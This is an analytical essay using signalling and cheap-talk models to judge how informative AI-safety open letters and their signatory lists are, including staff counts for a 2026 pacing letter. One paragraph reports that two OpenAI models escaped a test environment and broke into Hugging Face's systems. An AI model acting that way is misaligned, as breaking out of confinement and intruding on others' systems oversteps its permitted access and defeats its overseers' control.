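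Suppose a minister will act only if he thinks it at least 70% likely that AI is gravely dangerous, while the experts want him to act at 50%. Each expert has private evidence that is correct 60% of the time. Signing carries no penalty, so an expert should consider only the case in which her signature tips the minister, because otherwise it changes nothing. In that case his estimate is already 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If her own evidence is reassuring, multiplying those odds by 2/3 gives her an estimate of 61%. That is still above 50%, so she signs. Experts with alarming evidence sign too, so the minister learns nothing from the signatures.

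If each expert's evidence were right 80% of the time, a reassured expert would lower their estimate to 37% and stay off the list, and the number of names would become informative. In this example, that requires evidence that is right more than 70% of the time, which is the minister's own threshold. In *Slacktivism*, Ginzburg (2019) found a similar failure in a model of official online petitions, where a fixed number of signatures triggers a response and signing costs very little.

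Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, treat petitions as informal elections. They extend Battaglini's model by adding activists who sign regardless of what they know and a cost of signing that varies from person to person and is negative for people who enjoy it. People with very high costs never sign and those with very low costs always do, so all the information comes from the people in between, who sign only if their own evidence is alarming.

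Making it costly to sign can therefore make the failed petition work. Assuming her signature is decisive, an expert with alarming evidence puts the chance that acting is right at 78%, and one with reassuring evidence puts it at 61%. If each expert values a right decision at 1 unit and a wrong one at nothing, tipping the minister into acting is worth 0.56 units to the first and 0.22 to the second. A signing cost of 0.4 units multiplied by the chance that one signature is decisive would lead only the first expert to sign. But if the evidence is precise enough for a free petition to work, a cost can only do harm, by deterring worried people from signing.

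In this model, caring more about the outcome has the same effect as having less to lose by signing. Ekmekci and Lauermann conclude that eagerness may hurt credibility, which is awkward for a statement about extinction. Someone who thinks humanity's survival is at stake will find a difficult conversation with an employer trivial by comparison, and might sign on even weak evidence. A drawback that would deter weakly convinced people from signing a letter about parking may therefore not deter anyone from signing this statement.

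The activists matter because the minister can't subtract them from the total. How much he can learn from that total depends on how many more people sign when the danger is real than when it isn't, relative to the random variation in the count. The two official counts of the superintelligence statement differ by more than 60,000, which would hide anything a few hundred specialists did. A minister would do better to ignore that total and look at the specialists separately. Readers' indifference can also reinforce itself, since informed people have less reason to sign a list that nobody will act on, and the list is even less informative without them. Ekmekci and Lauermann find that a small increase in noise can make communication collapse altogether.

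They also consider a choice between two rival petitions, one for action and one against. With the reluctant minister and the 60% evidence from the example, the petition against action attracts no informed signers, because even reassured experts want him to act once he is on the brink of acting. When signing has some downside for everybody, one of the two petitions usually dies out even under better conditions, because falling support makes the minister give it less attention, which reduces support further. A shortage of open letters declaring AI safe is therefore weak evidence that experts agree it is dangerous. Rival petitions can coexist if some people enjoy signing and the experts' evidence is precise enough.

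### Signers who read the same papers

All these results assume that people's evidence is independent, given the truth, but AI researchers attend the same conferences and argue about the same experiments. In the extreme case, 300 experts rely on one report that is right 70% of the time, and they sign if it is alarming. Their 300 signatures together have a likelihood ratio of 70 to 30, or about 2.3, the same as one signature. Three experts with independent evidence of that quality, each signing only if it was alarming, would together give a ratio of nearly 13.

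But sharing evidence can also help, because it makes each signer better informed. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, predict that people who share what they know within large enough groups can make a protest informative when isolated individuals could not, and their experiments supported the prediction. In the example of the reluctant minister, an expert with one reassuring piece of evidence still wanted him to act. If she shares notes with one colleague and both have reassuring evidence, they arrive at about 51%, so they still sign. A group of three who all have reassuring evidence arrives at 41% and does not sign. With enough separate groups of three, the minister can learn from how many did not sign.

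But the groups have to be separate from each other. A list would be most informative to a reader if it had many small circles of signers who discuss AI among themselves, with each circle drawing on different evidence. The extinction statement has some of this variety, since a climate scientist and a chief technology officer probably became worried for different reasons. However, someone outside the field may have signed because he trusts Hinton or Bengio, in which case his signature adds little information beyond theirs.

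A statement also tells readers more when its signers have different interests. Lu (2017) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to several experts and found that it is best to consult people with small, opposite biases, although even they can't convey everything. A minister would learn more from a statement signed by a safety campaigner and an advocate of openly released models than from the same statement signed by two safety campaigners.

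### Which equilibrium are readers in?

An equilibrium is a set of habits that nobody gains by changing alone. The favorable results above describe equilibria in which readers pay attention. Every cheap-talk model also has a babbling equilibrium, in which speakers' messages have nothing to do with what they know and listeners ignore the messages. If ministers ignore open letters, experts have no reason to base their decision to sign on their evidence, and the ministers are then right to ignore the letters.

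Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd, in Sally's first example, for an employer to treat "my ability is high" as noise when the two share a language and Sally has no motive to lie. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, gives a more formal reason to expect communication. An expert who knows AI to be harmless would rather reveal this than have a minister ignore her. Under certain conditions, which the standard case meets, only the equilibrium with the most messages leaves her no reason to reveal it. At a bias of 0.1, that equilibrium is the one with the border at 0.3, where saying "low" already gets her within 0.05 of her ideal.

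This argument applies to one expert with a known bias, and Farrell and Rabin don't think people always end up in the most informative equilibrium. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and she will earn more if the employer hires her as a manager before she says which. In one equilibrium she tells the employer first, but only if the employer stubbornly misunderstands her when she says she won't tell. An executive who expects the government to ask for his help writing the rules has a similar reason to sign a warning and keep the details to himself.

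With several speakers, more than one level of trust can be stable. *Trust, Coordination, and The Industrial Organization of Political Activism* (Battaglini and Bénabou, 2003) models interest groups that pay a small cost to lobby. If a policy maker responds only when every group lobbies, a group's lobbying matters only when the others lobby too, so each can lobby on poor evidence. If one group is enough to persuade her, the silence of the others counts against it, so each group has to be more careful about when it lobbies. For some levels of disagreement between the groups and the policy maker, both patterns are stable.

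Battaglini and Bénabou suggest that this might help to explain why Italy lost 1,180 working days per thousand workers to strikes between 1960 and 1985 while Germany lost 37, although they accept that the countries also differed in other ways. Open letters could have the same problem. If officials respond only to very long lists of signatures, organisers will collect them, and people will sign with less thought because one more name hardly matters. Officials who took short lists seriously might get more careful signers, but the theory does not show which kind of official is reading the letters about AI.

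## The case that specific demands are more credible

An organiser who doesn't want to rely on officials carefully reading statements that are easy to sign can ask for something that unworried people would rather not sign. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which gave us the example of the student whose degree proves her ability, worked out how burdensome such an act has to be.

Spence's workers produce either 1 or 2 units, and the employer can't tell which before hiring. He pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. Education adds nothing to output in this example. It costs a less able worker *y*\* and an abler one half as much. The less able stay away if 2 − *y*\* is below 1, and the able enrol if 2 − *y*\*/2 is above 1. Both conditions hold when

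1 < *y*\* < 2

At *y*\* = 1.5, an able worker ends up with 1.25, more than the 1 she would get without studying. A less able worker who enrolled would end up with only 0.5.

For signatures, it is simpler to assume that the cost is the same for everyone and the value differs. In this invented example, signing a statement is worth 10 units to a worried expert and 2 to an unworried one.

| Cost of signing | Worried expert's net gain | Unworried expert's net gain | Who signs |
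|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | Both |
| 5 | 5 | −3 | Only the worried |
| 12 | −2 | −10 | Nobody |

Any cost between 2 and 10 separates worried people from unworried ones. Raising it from 3 to 9 cuts the worried signer's gain from 7 to 1 without sorting people any better. Spence noticed the same waste in education, where a higher requirement within the range takes more time and money but gives the employer no more information. An organiser who wants a credible list should therefore look for the mildest demand that unworried people will refuse.

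There may be no statement that worried experts would sign and unworried ones would not. Spence describes a similar problem with education as a signal of ability. If students could take education only in amounts of 1 or 3, then 1 would not set the able apart, and 3 would be more than they were willing to take. Only a few public statements attract much notice, and for a given group of experts, each of them may be too easy or too hard to sign.

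Signing a specific demand can hurt the signer in two ways. First, a government might adopt the demand, though a single signature rarely makes much difference to that. If signing raises the chance of a prohibition by one in ten thousand, and an executive would lose 1,000 units under it, his expected loss is 0.1. Second, investors, colleagues and journalists can react to the signature immediately. An executive who has called AI an extinction risk can tell investors that this is why a careful company should be in the lead. He will have a harder conversation with them if he has called for a ban on his company's main project.

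### Two camps

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, believes the superintelligence statement separated people whom the extinction statement had grouped together. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, October 2025) divides people who care about AI safety into two camps. Camp A thinks somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so its own company or country should do it first and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. Members of both camps signed the extinction statement, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Tegmark says he personally offered the new statement to the head of every US frontier AI company, and none of them signed.

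The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) is consistent with his account. It lists no corporate leader from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although a few staff at the first three had signed. The leaders' absence is better evidence than Meta's absence from the extinction statement, because readers know that somebody asked them to sign.

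But signing a specific demand is evidence about a person's policy views more than about their fear. By Tegmark's own description, a member of Camp A can consider superintelligence terribly dangerous and want a careful developer to reach it before a careless one. Suppose that 60 out of 100 experts are worried and 20 of them want a prohibition, as do 5 of the 40 unworried experts, for other reasons. If everybody who wants a prohibition signs and nobody else does, the list identifies supporters of a prohibition perfectly but is a much poorer guide to who is worried. A third of the worried experts and an eighth of the unworried ones have signed, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, and 40 of the 75 who didn't sign are worried.

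People also want a prohibition for reasons other than fear of extinction. In a podcast debate, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark described what some of the early signers had told him. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Others feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and many religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. All of them could sign the superintelligence statement because it calls for a prohibition without committing signers to a particular reason. Signing the extinction statement, which named a danger but no specific response, is therefore better evidence that someone fears extinction.

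Some readers of Tegmark's post disliked the division itself. One argued that people who favour incompatible strategies are not necessarily two groups, since many are confused about a hard subject and could still change their minds. Another pointed out that Camp B includes both people who never want superintelligence and people who want to wait until it is safe. The prohibition statement pools these two, as the extinction statement pooled Tegmark's camps. This matters little in the near term because both want the same thing, but they would want different things if scientists ever agreed that the work was safe.

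### Company heads who say they would slow down

A later blog post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, bases its case on the heads' own remarks. Elon Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have each said that they would slow down if they could, or that they wish they had more time. The post argues that these remarks differ little from the statement, and that employees should press their leaders to sign. It also suggests that the leaders may find it convenient to believe that coordination is impossible.

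A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, but a general ban would make the rivals stop too. A company head who really would slow down if everyone did should therefore value a ban highly. If someone says he would slow down but refuses to support a ban, either he doesn't mean it or signing has some drawback that the post leaves out.

A commenter suggested such a cost: someone who calls for collective action without intending to act alone looks like a hypocrite, and the superintelligence statement has no explicit condition to protect him. The commenter wanted the wording to make clear that any implied commitment applies only if the whole world coordinates.

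That condition would make it easier for sincere heads to sign, but also for insincere ones. Suppose a head puts the chance of worldwide agreement at 1%. If he promises to accept a loss of 100 units when it happens, his expected loss is 1 unit, which is less than the 2 units he would gain from good publicity. He would sign whether or not he was worried, so readers couldn't tell from his signature which was true, just as they couldn't with the extinction statement. But refusals would become more revealing, because a head who turned down a promise with so small an expected loss would have few excuses.

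Musk had earlier signed a specific demand, the March 2023 pause letter, months before his company xAI released its first model. The comparison is rough because the two texts differ, but by 2025 he also had much more to lose from a demand to stop.

### The same demand at different prices

The cost of signing a demand depends on who signs it. Calling for a prohibition might cost an employee of an AI company 12 units and a retired professor nothing. If signing is still worth 10 to someone who is worried and 2 to someone who isn't, a worried employee stays silent, while a professor signs whether or not he is worried. Suppose an organiser sends the text to 100 employees and 100 retired professors, and half of each group is worried. All 100 professors sign and none of the employees do. Half of the signers are worried, which is what a reader would have guessed without the list.

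The unworried professor might still refuse to sign because he dislikes the policy, for example if he expects advanced AI to cure diseases. But if he has no strong view, or would enjoy annoying technology companies, he has no reason to refuse. In that case, signing the call for a ban is cheap talk for him, even though the ban is far more specific than the extinction statement.

Spence's model suggests how readers can allow for this. He distinguishes signals, which people can alter, from indices, which are visible traits they can't alter, such as age. An employer who sees both can judge each visible group by its own standard. In one of Spence's cases, able men need 1.1 units of education to prove their ability and able women need 1.9, although the two groups have the same abilities and the same costs. A signer's job is not as fixed as her age, but readers can use it in the same way. In the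 invented example, they would interpret the same prohibition differently for each kind of signer:

| Signer | Cost of signing | Who signs | What a signature shows | What a missing name shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired professor | 0 | Worried and unworried | Nothing | No such case |
| Academic with company funding | 5 | Only the worried | Worry | Lack of worry |
| Company employee | 12 | Nobody | No such case | Nothing |

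Real groups are less uniform, and a few employees did sign. Either they valued a prohibition at well over 10 units or they had tolerant managers. In the first case, their signatures are much stronger evidence than a professor's. Tegmark mentions someone at a leading company who would have signed but feared for his career. Tegmark has offered to hold employees' signatures until an agreed number of colleagues sign too. For most staff, signing a milder text may come closer to the level of risk that only worried employees would accept. Far more employees signed the pacing letter, though some may have signed without being worried because it carried little risk.

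A company's leader may have so much to lose by signing that refusing reveals nothing new. Spence argues that when people would lose far more than they would gain by changing a characteristic, they stop changing it and it works as an index. In his example, lenders take home ownership into account, but nobody would buy a house just to get a loan. Similarly, if Altman doesn't sign a call for a prohibition, that may show only that he runs OpenAI.

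One company head did sign. The Future of Life Institute's table includes Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company z.AI, also known as Zhipu, so running an AI company doesn't always keep someone from signing. Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025) reported that three weeks before the statement's launch, Zhang said superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass humans only in some respects, and that he considered the concept too vague for a precise timeline. If he thinks a machine better than everyone at nearly everything is a distant prospect, he could sign the prohibition without giving up anything he plans to do soon. He may also have signed because his company might gain if the leading American companies had to stop, or simply because he is worried, and his signature is consistent with all three explanations.

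Timing also affects how much other signers give up by signing. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* places the superintelligence statement between the other two, because it is more prescriptive than the extinction statement but doesn't ask for an immediate pause. He adds that its loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version would hardly affect AI development in the meantime. thezvi signed both statements but had declined to sign the pause letter. Together, the three decisions reveal his position more precisely than any one of them would. He wants to stop superintelligence, but in 2023 he would not ask for an immediate halt to the next generation of models.

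### A prohibition on what?

The demand doesn't define superintelligence, which the Institute describes only in an introductory paragraph. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser then working at a think tank, was one of the prohibition's main critics in 2025. He signed the pacing letter in 2026 as an OpenAI employee. In his debate with Tegmark, he said that a ban would need a law defining superintelligence, and that any definition would probably catch useful systems. He imagined a future GPT-7 that solves old problems in mathematics and is better than any human at programming and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by roughly 2030 and did not consider it inherently dangerous.

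According to thezvi, Ball also said that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". This is a signalling argument as well as a legal one. While the details are unsettled, each signer can imagine the prohibition that suits them best, which makes signing easier than if they had to accept a specific one.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and the agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about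 $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

An academic with 17 such chips in her laboratory could sign the superintelligence statement without much thought, but this agreement would subject her own equipment to inspection. Scher and colleagues also admit that their plan would sacrifice some beneficial uses of AI and the American lead in the technology. Someone who endorsed it after reading those terms would show far more about how much they would give up to prevent superintelligence. The retired professor, who has no chips, could still endorse it without giving anything up.

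Tegmark says he deliberately left the statement vague and calls the vagueness "a feature". He compares it to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters could rightly call for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". In his view, broad agreement creates the political will, and experts and legislators then settle the wording. He thinks the eventual law wouldn't need to define superintelligence. It could require a company to show independent experts that a powerful system would stay under control and would not, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons. Ball replies that a child labour ban is far easier to implement and that no company can prove a negative. He fears that a regulator with such broad powers might block a harmless model because it threatened jobs.

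Tegmark's defence of leaving out the definition works for building a coalition, but it weakens the claim that the statement is credible because it is specific. Hendrycks kept the extinction statement short for much the same reason. If the missing definition attracts people who would reject every actual law, their signatures are poor evidence that they support one.

The missing definition matters more when signers disagree widely about what it should be. Opponents of child labour might argue over whether the limit should be 14 or 16, but they would agree that a seven-year-old should not work in a coal mine. The disagreement about superintelligence is wider. Ball thought his imagined GPT-7 could reasonably count as superintelligent, while Tegmark had in mind machines that do everything better than people, including AI research and building robot factories. Two people could therefore sign the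 same prohibition and disagree about whether it covered GPT-7.

The organisers may also misjudge how strongly people will object to a particular clause. Ball told Scott Alexander, who had defended the statement, that he would have kept quiet if it had said nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition about proving safety first because he did not see how researchers could do the necessary work under a ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised because he had assumed the drafters added the condition to win over people like Ball.

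## The case that specific demands only shorten the list

People who share a worry can still disagree about the remedy, so any added clause can lose a statement goodwill, as the safety condition did with Ball. A signature on a detailed demand may be better evidence about the signer. But if each added detail drives away more worried people, the list may become too short to show how common the worry is.

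The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition and has far more signatures than the extinction statement, which seems to contradict this. The Center for AI Safety described the superintelligence statement's signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. But anyone could sign that statement, while the extinction statement was only for experts and public figures. A fairer test would offer different texts to the same kind of people. The closest example is the staff of the leading AI companies.

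### Company staff on two texts

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute counted the current company staff who had signed its call for a prohibition. Andrew Trask made a similar count for the pacing letter on its launch day, 28 July 2026, and thezvi reprints that count.

| Company | Signed the superintelligence statement | Signed the pacing letter | Pacing signers as a share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
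| Anthropic | 6 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 15 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

The pacing letter drew 73 times as many names from these companies. At Meta, where the Institute had found no signers, 62 people signed the pacing letter on its first day.

Trask's figures are rough, but the errors are too small to explain a 73-fold gap. He searched the letter's web page for each company's name, which would also count the names printed under signers' comments, and he took the headcounts from LinkedIn. The saved copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from the same day lists slightly fewer signers from each company (533, 330 and 191). The Google percentage is the least reliable because the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, while the headcount seems to cover only DeepMind.

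The wording may not explain all of it either, because much else had changed in nine months. Shortly before the pacing letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In June, as Nolan reports, Anthropic had warned that Claude was already writing most of the code merged into the company's codebase. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the letter, introduced it in his newsletter with "After the warning shots come the pleas" (Clark). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus in the industry that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk starting one alone.

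Signers would also have been in different company. An outside campaign group ran the superintelligence statement, and its best-known supporters included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon (Nolan 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). One signer complained under Tegmark's post that the announcement email's line "Let's take our future back from Big Tech" might put off undecided people at those companies. Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign the pacing letter, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Signers could also withhold their names from the public list, and 267 of the 1,134 on the saved copy did. The other 867 were named, so anonymity alone can't account for the difference.

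All these changes probably favoured the pacing letter, so we can't tell from the comparison how many signers the call for a prohibition lost because of its wording.

Another staff letter from 2026 suggests that detail doesn't always shorten a list. In *We Will Not Be Divided*, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to keep refusing to let the US military use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. The letter specified who should refuse what, and to whom, yet Diop, in *Google and OpenAI Employees Sign Letter Backing Anthropic in Pentagon Standoff*, reported over 450 signatures. Almost 400 were from Google, about twice as many Google names as Trask found on the pacing letter. Perhaps a detailed demand can attract many signers when most of the people it reaches agree with the details.

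### What a missing name means

Six signatures from Anthropic could mean that only six of its staff wanted a prohibition, or that 600 did and 99% of them kept quiet. Readers can't tell from the list whether the missing names reflect disagreement or fear.

Fear for his career kept at least one person, an acquaintance of Tegmark's, off the list. But some people who replied to Tegmark's post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, refused to sign because they objected to the statement itself. One commenter, evidently an OpenAI employee, thought it was too vague to turn into good law and expected a prohibition to push development into secrecy. He encouraged colleagues who agreed with the statement to sign it, and suggested they ask people who had signed a petition for SB 1047 whether doing so had hurt them. He hadn't heard of anyone it had hurt. Someone replied that staff might also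 be considering how a signature would look in the future, which current colleagues can't predict.

The OpenAI employee said he wanted thoughtful regulation, but that doesn't show he was worried in the sense used here. A better example is a commenter who had signed the extinction statement in 2023 but refused to sign the new one because of the words "strong public buy-in". Decades in California had made the commenter sceptical of direct democracy, and the comment listed seat-belt laws and the smallpox vaccine as good things the public had opposed. The commenter would have signed the new statement if it had contained only its first clause.

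A third commenter, who leaned towards Tegmark's Camp A, wanted more detail. He thought vague calls for a worldwide ban were unconvincing while Russia was at war in Europe, and would have preferred something closer to New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Readers therefore objected to the prohibition for different reasons, one because it went too far and another because it lacked practical detail.

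The most worried people may also decline to sign. *williamkiely's Shortform* quotes an account saying that Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he wanted governments to ban frontier development outright. Readers know that Yudkowsky is worried, but they know much less about the views of most researchers. Tsvi, another writer on AI risk, nearly didn't sign the superintelligence statement because it seemed to permit superhuman AI once scientists and the public had agreed to it. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* reprints the comment in which he explained this and accepted the wording as technically right.

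A list of signatories can be short even if nobody fears their employer. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, whose authors include a blogger called Ishual, describes an attempt to collect signatures for a ban, mostly from safety researchers outside the frontier labs. Some agreed with the statement's view but declined because they disliked an ambiguous term, wanted their own concern included, or wanted a clear procedure for lifting the ban. Others felt qualified to judge the danger but not to recommend a policy, and some preferred not to put themselves forward. Ishual doesn't report how many people gave each reason, so we can't tell which matters most.

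Ishual replied to the objectors that a short text with many names creates common knowledge, while a careful one with few names doesn't. One commenter thought the organisers should have asked the main researchers what they would sign before drafting the text, as the commenter believed the Center for AI Safety had done in 2023.

Offering anonymity makes missing names a little easier to interpret, because people who still don't sign are less likely to be afraid. About 24% of the pacing letter's early signers withheld their names, compared with roughly half for *We Will Not Be Divided*. Of the 149 US National Science Foundation employees who signed a petition against the administration's treatment of their agency, 101 did so anonymously, Eos reported. They had reason to, since another agency had put about 140 staff on leave days after a similar letter. If fear had been as strong at the AI companies,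 more of the pacing letter's signers would probably have hidden their names. So most of the employees who didn't sign it probably had other reasons, such as never having seen it.

But anonymous signatures are useful only for counting. In 2025, more than 1,000 unnamed Amazon employees signed a letter warning about the company's AI plans (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). A reader can't find out whether any of them works on AI or had already been saying the same thing for years.

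Fear can also push people to sign. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter calling on the board that had dismissed Sam Altman to resign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, agreed that the board should go but did not sign, because the letter didn't ask for the new board to be independent. He also noted pressure to sign. *OpenAI #8* points out that a large share of those who had refused were gone within six months, and suggests that many colleagues signed to protect themselves. In such a workplace, refusing to sign may show more conviction than signing.

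The ambiguity disappears if people explain why they didn't sign. Anthropic did not sign a 2026 open letter in favour of openly released AI models, but three days later it published its own position, as Willison recounts, so readers could see that it was worried about misuse and authoritarian governments. But few individual researchers publish a statement about a letter they haven't signed.

### Discounting the usual names

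A specific demand may also change who remains on the list. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, studied how a political leader should interpret the size of a protest when taking part is costly. Some participants, whom she called extremists, act regardless of what they privately know because they want to move policy in their direction. Others with strong interests stay home, hoping the leader will decide without good information. Many moderates are nearly indifferent between the policies, so they don't bother to act.

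That leaves the activist moderates, who care enough to act but do so only if their own information supports it. In Lohmann's model, the leader learns only from their participation, so she subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout and changes policy only if the remainder exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an official expects 80 committed campaigners to sign any statement against AI companies, and will act if at least 50 other people sign. A vague text attracts 300 names, which leaves 220 after she subtracts the campaigners, so she acts. A detailed text attracts 90, which leaves 10, so she does nothing. She might reasonably accept fewer than 50 for the detailed text, since a moderate who signs it must have found the evidence alarming. But if the detail has driven away every moderate, lowering the threshold won't help, and the short list of known advocates that remains may persuade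 nobody, even though they are all sincere.

When signatures are public, the official can check which names she would have predicted, which is better than just subtracting the number she expected. Bengio's was easy to predict, but Bannon's and Susan Rice's were harder, so the superintelligence statement drew more than the usual signers. Surprising signers aren't necessarily informed, though, and she can learn something about the politics of AI from Bannon's signature but little about whether AI is dangerous.

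Rewording a statement cannot reveal what Lohmann's silent extremists know. An executive who has seen alarming test results but would lose money under regulation will not sign either a vague statement or a specific one.

Lohmann's later paper, *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (1995), models people who can act for the status quo, act against it or abstain, and a policymaker who learns from the abstentions as well as the actions. With an AI statement, the policymaker would also learn from the people who didn't sign.

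### One thousand experts

An invented example shows what a longer list of signatories can add. Of 1,000 experts, half are worried about AI risk. If organisers offer all of them a vague text, 60% of the worried and 30% of the unworried sign. If they offer a specific text instead, only 5% of the worried and 0.2% of the unworried sign. Someone reading the list knows these rates, but not how many experts are worried.

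| | Vague text | Specific text |
|---|---|---|
| Expected signatures | 450 | 26 |
| Chance that a signer is worried | 67% | 96% |
| Chance that a non-signer is worried | 36% | 49% |
| Experts a reader would classify correctly | 650 | 524 |
| Standard error of the estimated worried share | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The first three rows assume an even chance that any given expert is worried. Signing the specific text is much stronger evidence that an expert is worried than signing the vague one. But the other 974 experts remain about as likely to be worried as they were before. A reader who guesses that signers are worried and everyone else isn't would be right about 650 experts with the vague text and 524 with the specific one, which is barely better than guessing at random.

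To estimate the worried share from the count, let *w* be the signing rate of worried experts, *u* the rate of unworried ones and *s* the fraction of all experts who sign. Then:

estimated worried share = (*s* − *u*)/(*w* − *u*)

With 450 signatures on the vague text, the estimate is (0.45 − 0.3)/0.3, or one half, which is correct. Its standard error is how far chance typically throws it off. The vague count typically varies by about 15 signatures, and replacing one unworried expert with a worried one adds 0.3 expected signatures. A chance difference of 15 therefore looks like 50 more worried experts, or 0.05 of the total. The specific count typically varies by only about 5 signatures, but the same replacement adds just 0.048, so a chance difference of 5 looks like roughly 100 more worried experts, or 0.10 of the total.

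A journalist looking for one worried expert to interview should therefore use the specific list, while a minister who wants to know how widespread the worry is should use the vague one. The specific list gives the minister a less precise estimate because so few worried people sign it. If nearly 19% of them did, with the ratio between the two groups unchanged at 25, its standard error would match the vague list's, at about 0.05. If worried experts broadly accepted a detailed demand, one list would serve both readers.

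The calculation assumes that experts decide independently. If they decided in blocks of ten like-minded colleagues, both standard errors would be about three times as large.

### When nobody knows the signing rates

The minister's estimate also depends on *w* and *u*, and nobody knows these rates for real statements. Suppose a famous name makes the vague text fashionable, so that 70% of the worried and 40% of the unworried sign. The count rises to 550. A minister who still assumes rates of 60% and 30% concludes that 83% of experts are worried, when the true share is 50%. This mistake is more than six times the standard error, and surveying ten times as many experts would not reduce it.

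The specific text is no safer. If both of its signing rates halve, perhaps because the organisers sent the email in August, only 13 experts sign and the minister concludes that 23% are worried. Inferences about individual signers are more reliable because they depend on the ratio of the rates, and go wrong only if that ratio changes. Even when the vague text is fashionable and the specific one is neglected, a signer of the vague text is worried with probability 64%, and a signer of the specific text with probability 96%. But if 1% of unworried experts signed the specific text because they dislike technology companies, the 96% would fall to 83%.

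So the argument for long lists is weaker than the example of the thousand experts makes it seem. A count of real signatures can't be converted into a share of worried people without outside evidence, such as an anonymous survey of the same population. Offering several texts to the same experts might also help. A single text yields one number, the count, but there are three unknowns: the share of experts who are worried, the rate at which worried experts sign, and the rate at which unworried experts sign. Three texts sort the experts into eight groups according to which ones they signed, which gives seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. This works only if nothing except worry links a person's decisions, so it fails if some people sign petitions more readily than others regardless of worry. It also requires offering every text to the same experts, whereas the real AI statements went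 to different people in different years.

Long lists do allow comparisons between groups. The pacing letter was signed by 9.8% of Anthropic's staff and 3.3% of OpenAI's, a gap too large to be chance. The call for a prohibition drew 6, 4 and 5 signatures, counts so close that chance could easily change their order. But the gap on the pacing letter doesn't show that worry is three times as common at Anthropic, because the company's chief executive and several co-founders signed it, which may have encouraged colleagues to sign whether or not they were worried.

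### What a letter can say and who will sign it

Organisers can recover some of the missing detail by letting signers add comments. The superintelligence statement allows each signer up to 600 characters, and *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* suggests using them to state reservations. A libertarian who distrusts a public veto could then sign the same text as someone who wants one. The pacing letter also allows comments, but on the saved copy only 70 of its 1,134 signers, about 6%, had written one, so readers have only the shared text for the rest.

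That text doesn't ask for a slowdown now. thezvi considers this one of the drafters' best decisions, along with writing "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". If he is right, these people would not have signed a letter demanding one, even anonymously, because they disagreed with the demand.

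A demand that goes too far may also hurt people who never signed it. thezvi refused to sign the pause letter in 2023 because he thought it deeply flawed, but he was initially glad it existed. In his essay on the superintelligence statement, he called that reaction a mistake. He wrote that opponents had for years used the pause letter to claim that anyone worried about advanced AI must want an immediate halt, and that the letter had also weakened the extinction statement.

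In his essay on the pacing letter, thezvi placed it on the "Pareto Frontier", meaning that the drafters could not have said more without losing signers, or gained signers without saying less. Checking this would require knowing who would have signed versions that were never published. He would have been more explicit about the risk to humanity's survival, but he endorsed the letter as it was.

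## The case that only conduct counts

Meredith Whittaker thought the signers of the extinction statement could show they were serious only by acting on it. She had worked on AI at Google until the company pushed her out in 2019, and was running the foundation behind the Signal messaging app when the statement appeared. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* she said people would know the statement wasn't "just theater" when its signers "quit their jobs, unplug the data centers" and acted to stop AI development. She said some of them were among the few people in the world who could do this, and compared them to a US president publicly asking somebody to issue an executive order.

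Her test suits the company heads she had in mind, but it doesn't apply to most of the other signers. Bill McKibben doesn't run a data centre that he could shut down, and a professor's resignation from a university would only confuse people.

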